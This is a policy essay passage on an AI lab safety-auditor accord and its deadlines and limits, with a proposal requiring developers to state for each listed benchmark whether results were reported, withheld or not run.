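The original text had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on dates in December. By 31 December 2026, each was to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each was to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

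The accord mainly affects the choice of outside auditors. Each company must accept an auditor, but it chooses which one, and the auditor reports to the company's board instead of the public. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor with a narrow assignment. Even a thorough auditor would be checking whether the company's controls work, which would not give customers a score they can compare across companies.

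*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord deliberately light-touch but notes that it mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start". Any law Congress writes could require auditors to publish their findings and finish by a fixed date.

The federal government's reviews of new models are less open than the accord. On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the reviews' voluntary framework, which supports a 2 June executive order (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Publishing it would show what officials test for, even if the results stayed secret.

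### Requiring a reason for every gap

A law or leaderboard rule could set a short list of benchmarks and require each developer to mark every one as reported, run but withheld, or not run, with a reason for each gap. This could improve comparisons without forcing developers to publish dangerous or commercially sensitive results. It would also limit their choice of benchmarks and take them very little time.

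The marks would matter because readers could tell developers hiding bad results from those with no results, which they cannot do in the earlier model of partial silence. Developers with the better hidden scores would then have a reason to publish them, and the unravelling could continue, at least if readers are sceptical.

The rule would need a penalty for false answers. SB 53 already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a legislature could extend that prohibition to statements about which tests a developer ran. An external auditor could check the answers against the developer's computing records, which should be much cheaper than repeating the tests.

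Developers could respond by skipping tests they expected their models to do badly on, since "not run" would then be a truthful answer. An organiser could run those tests itself on public models, but someone would have to require developers to run them on unreleased ones.
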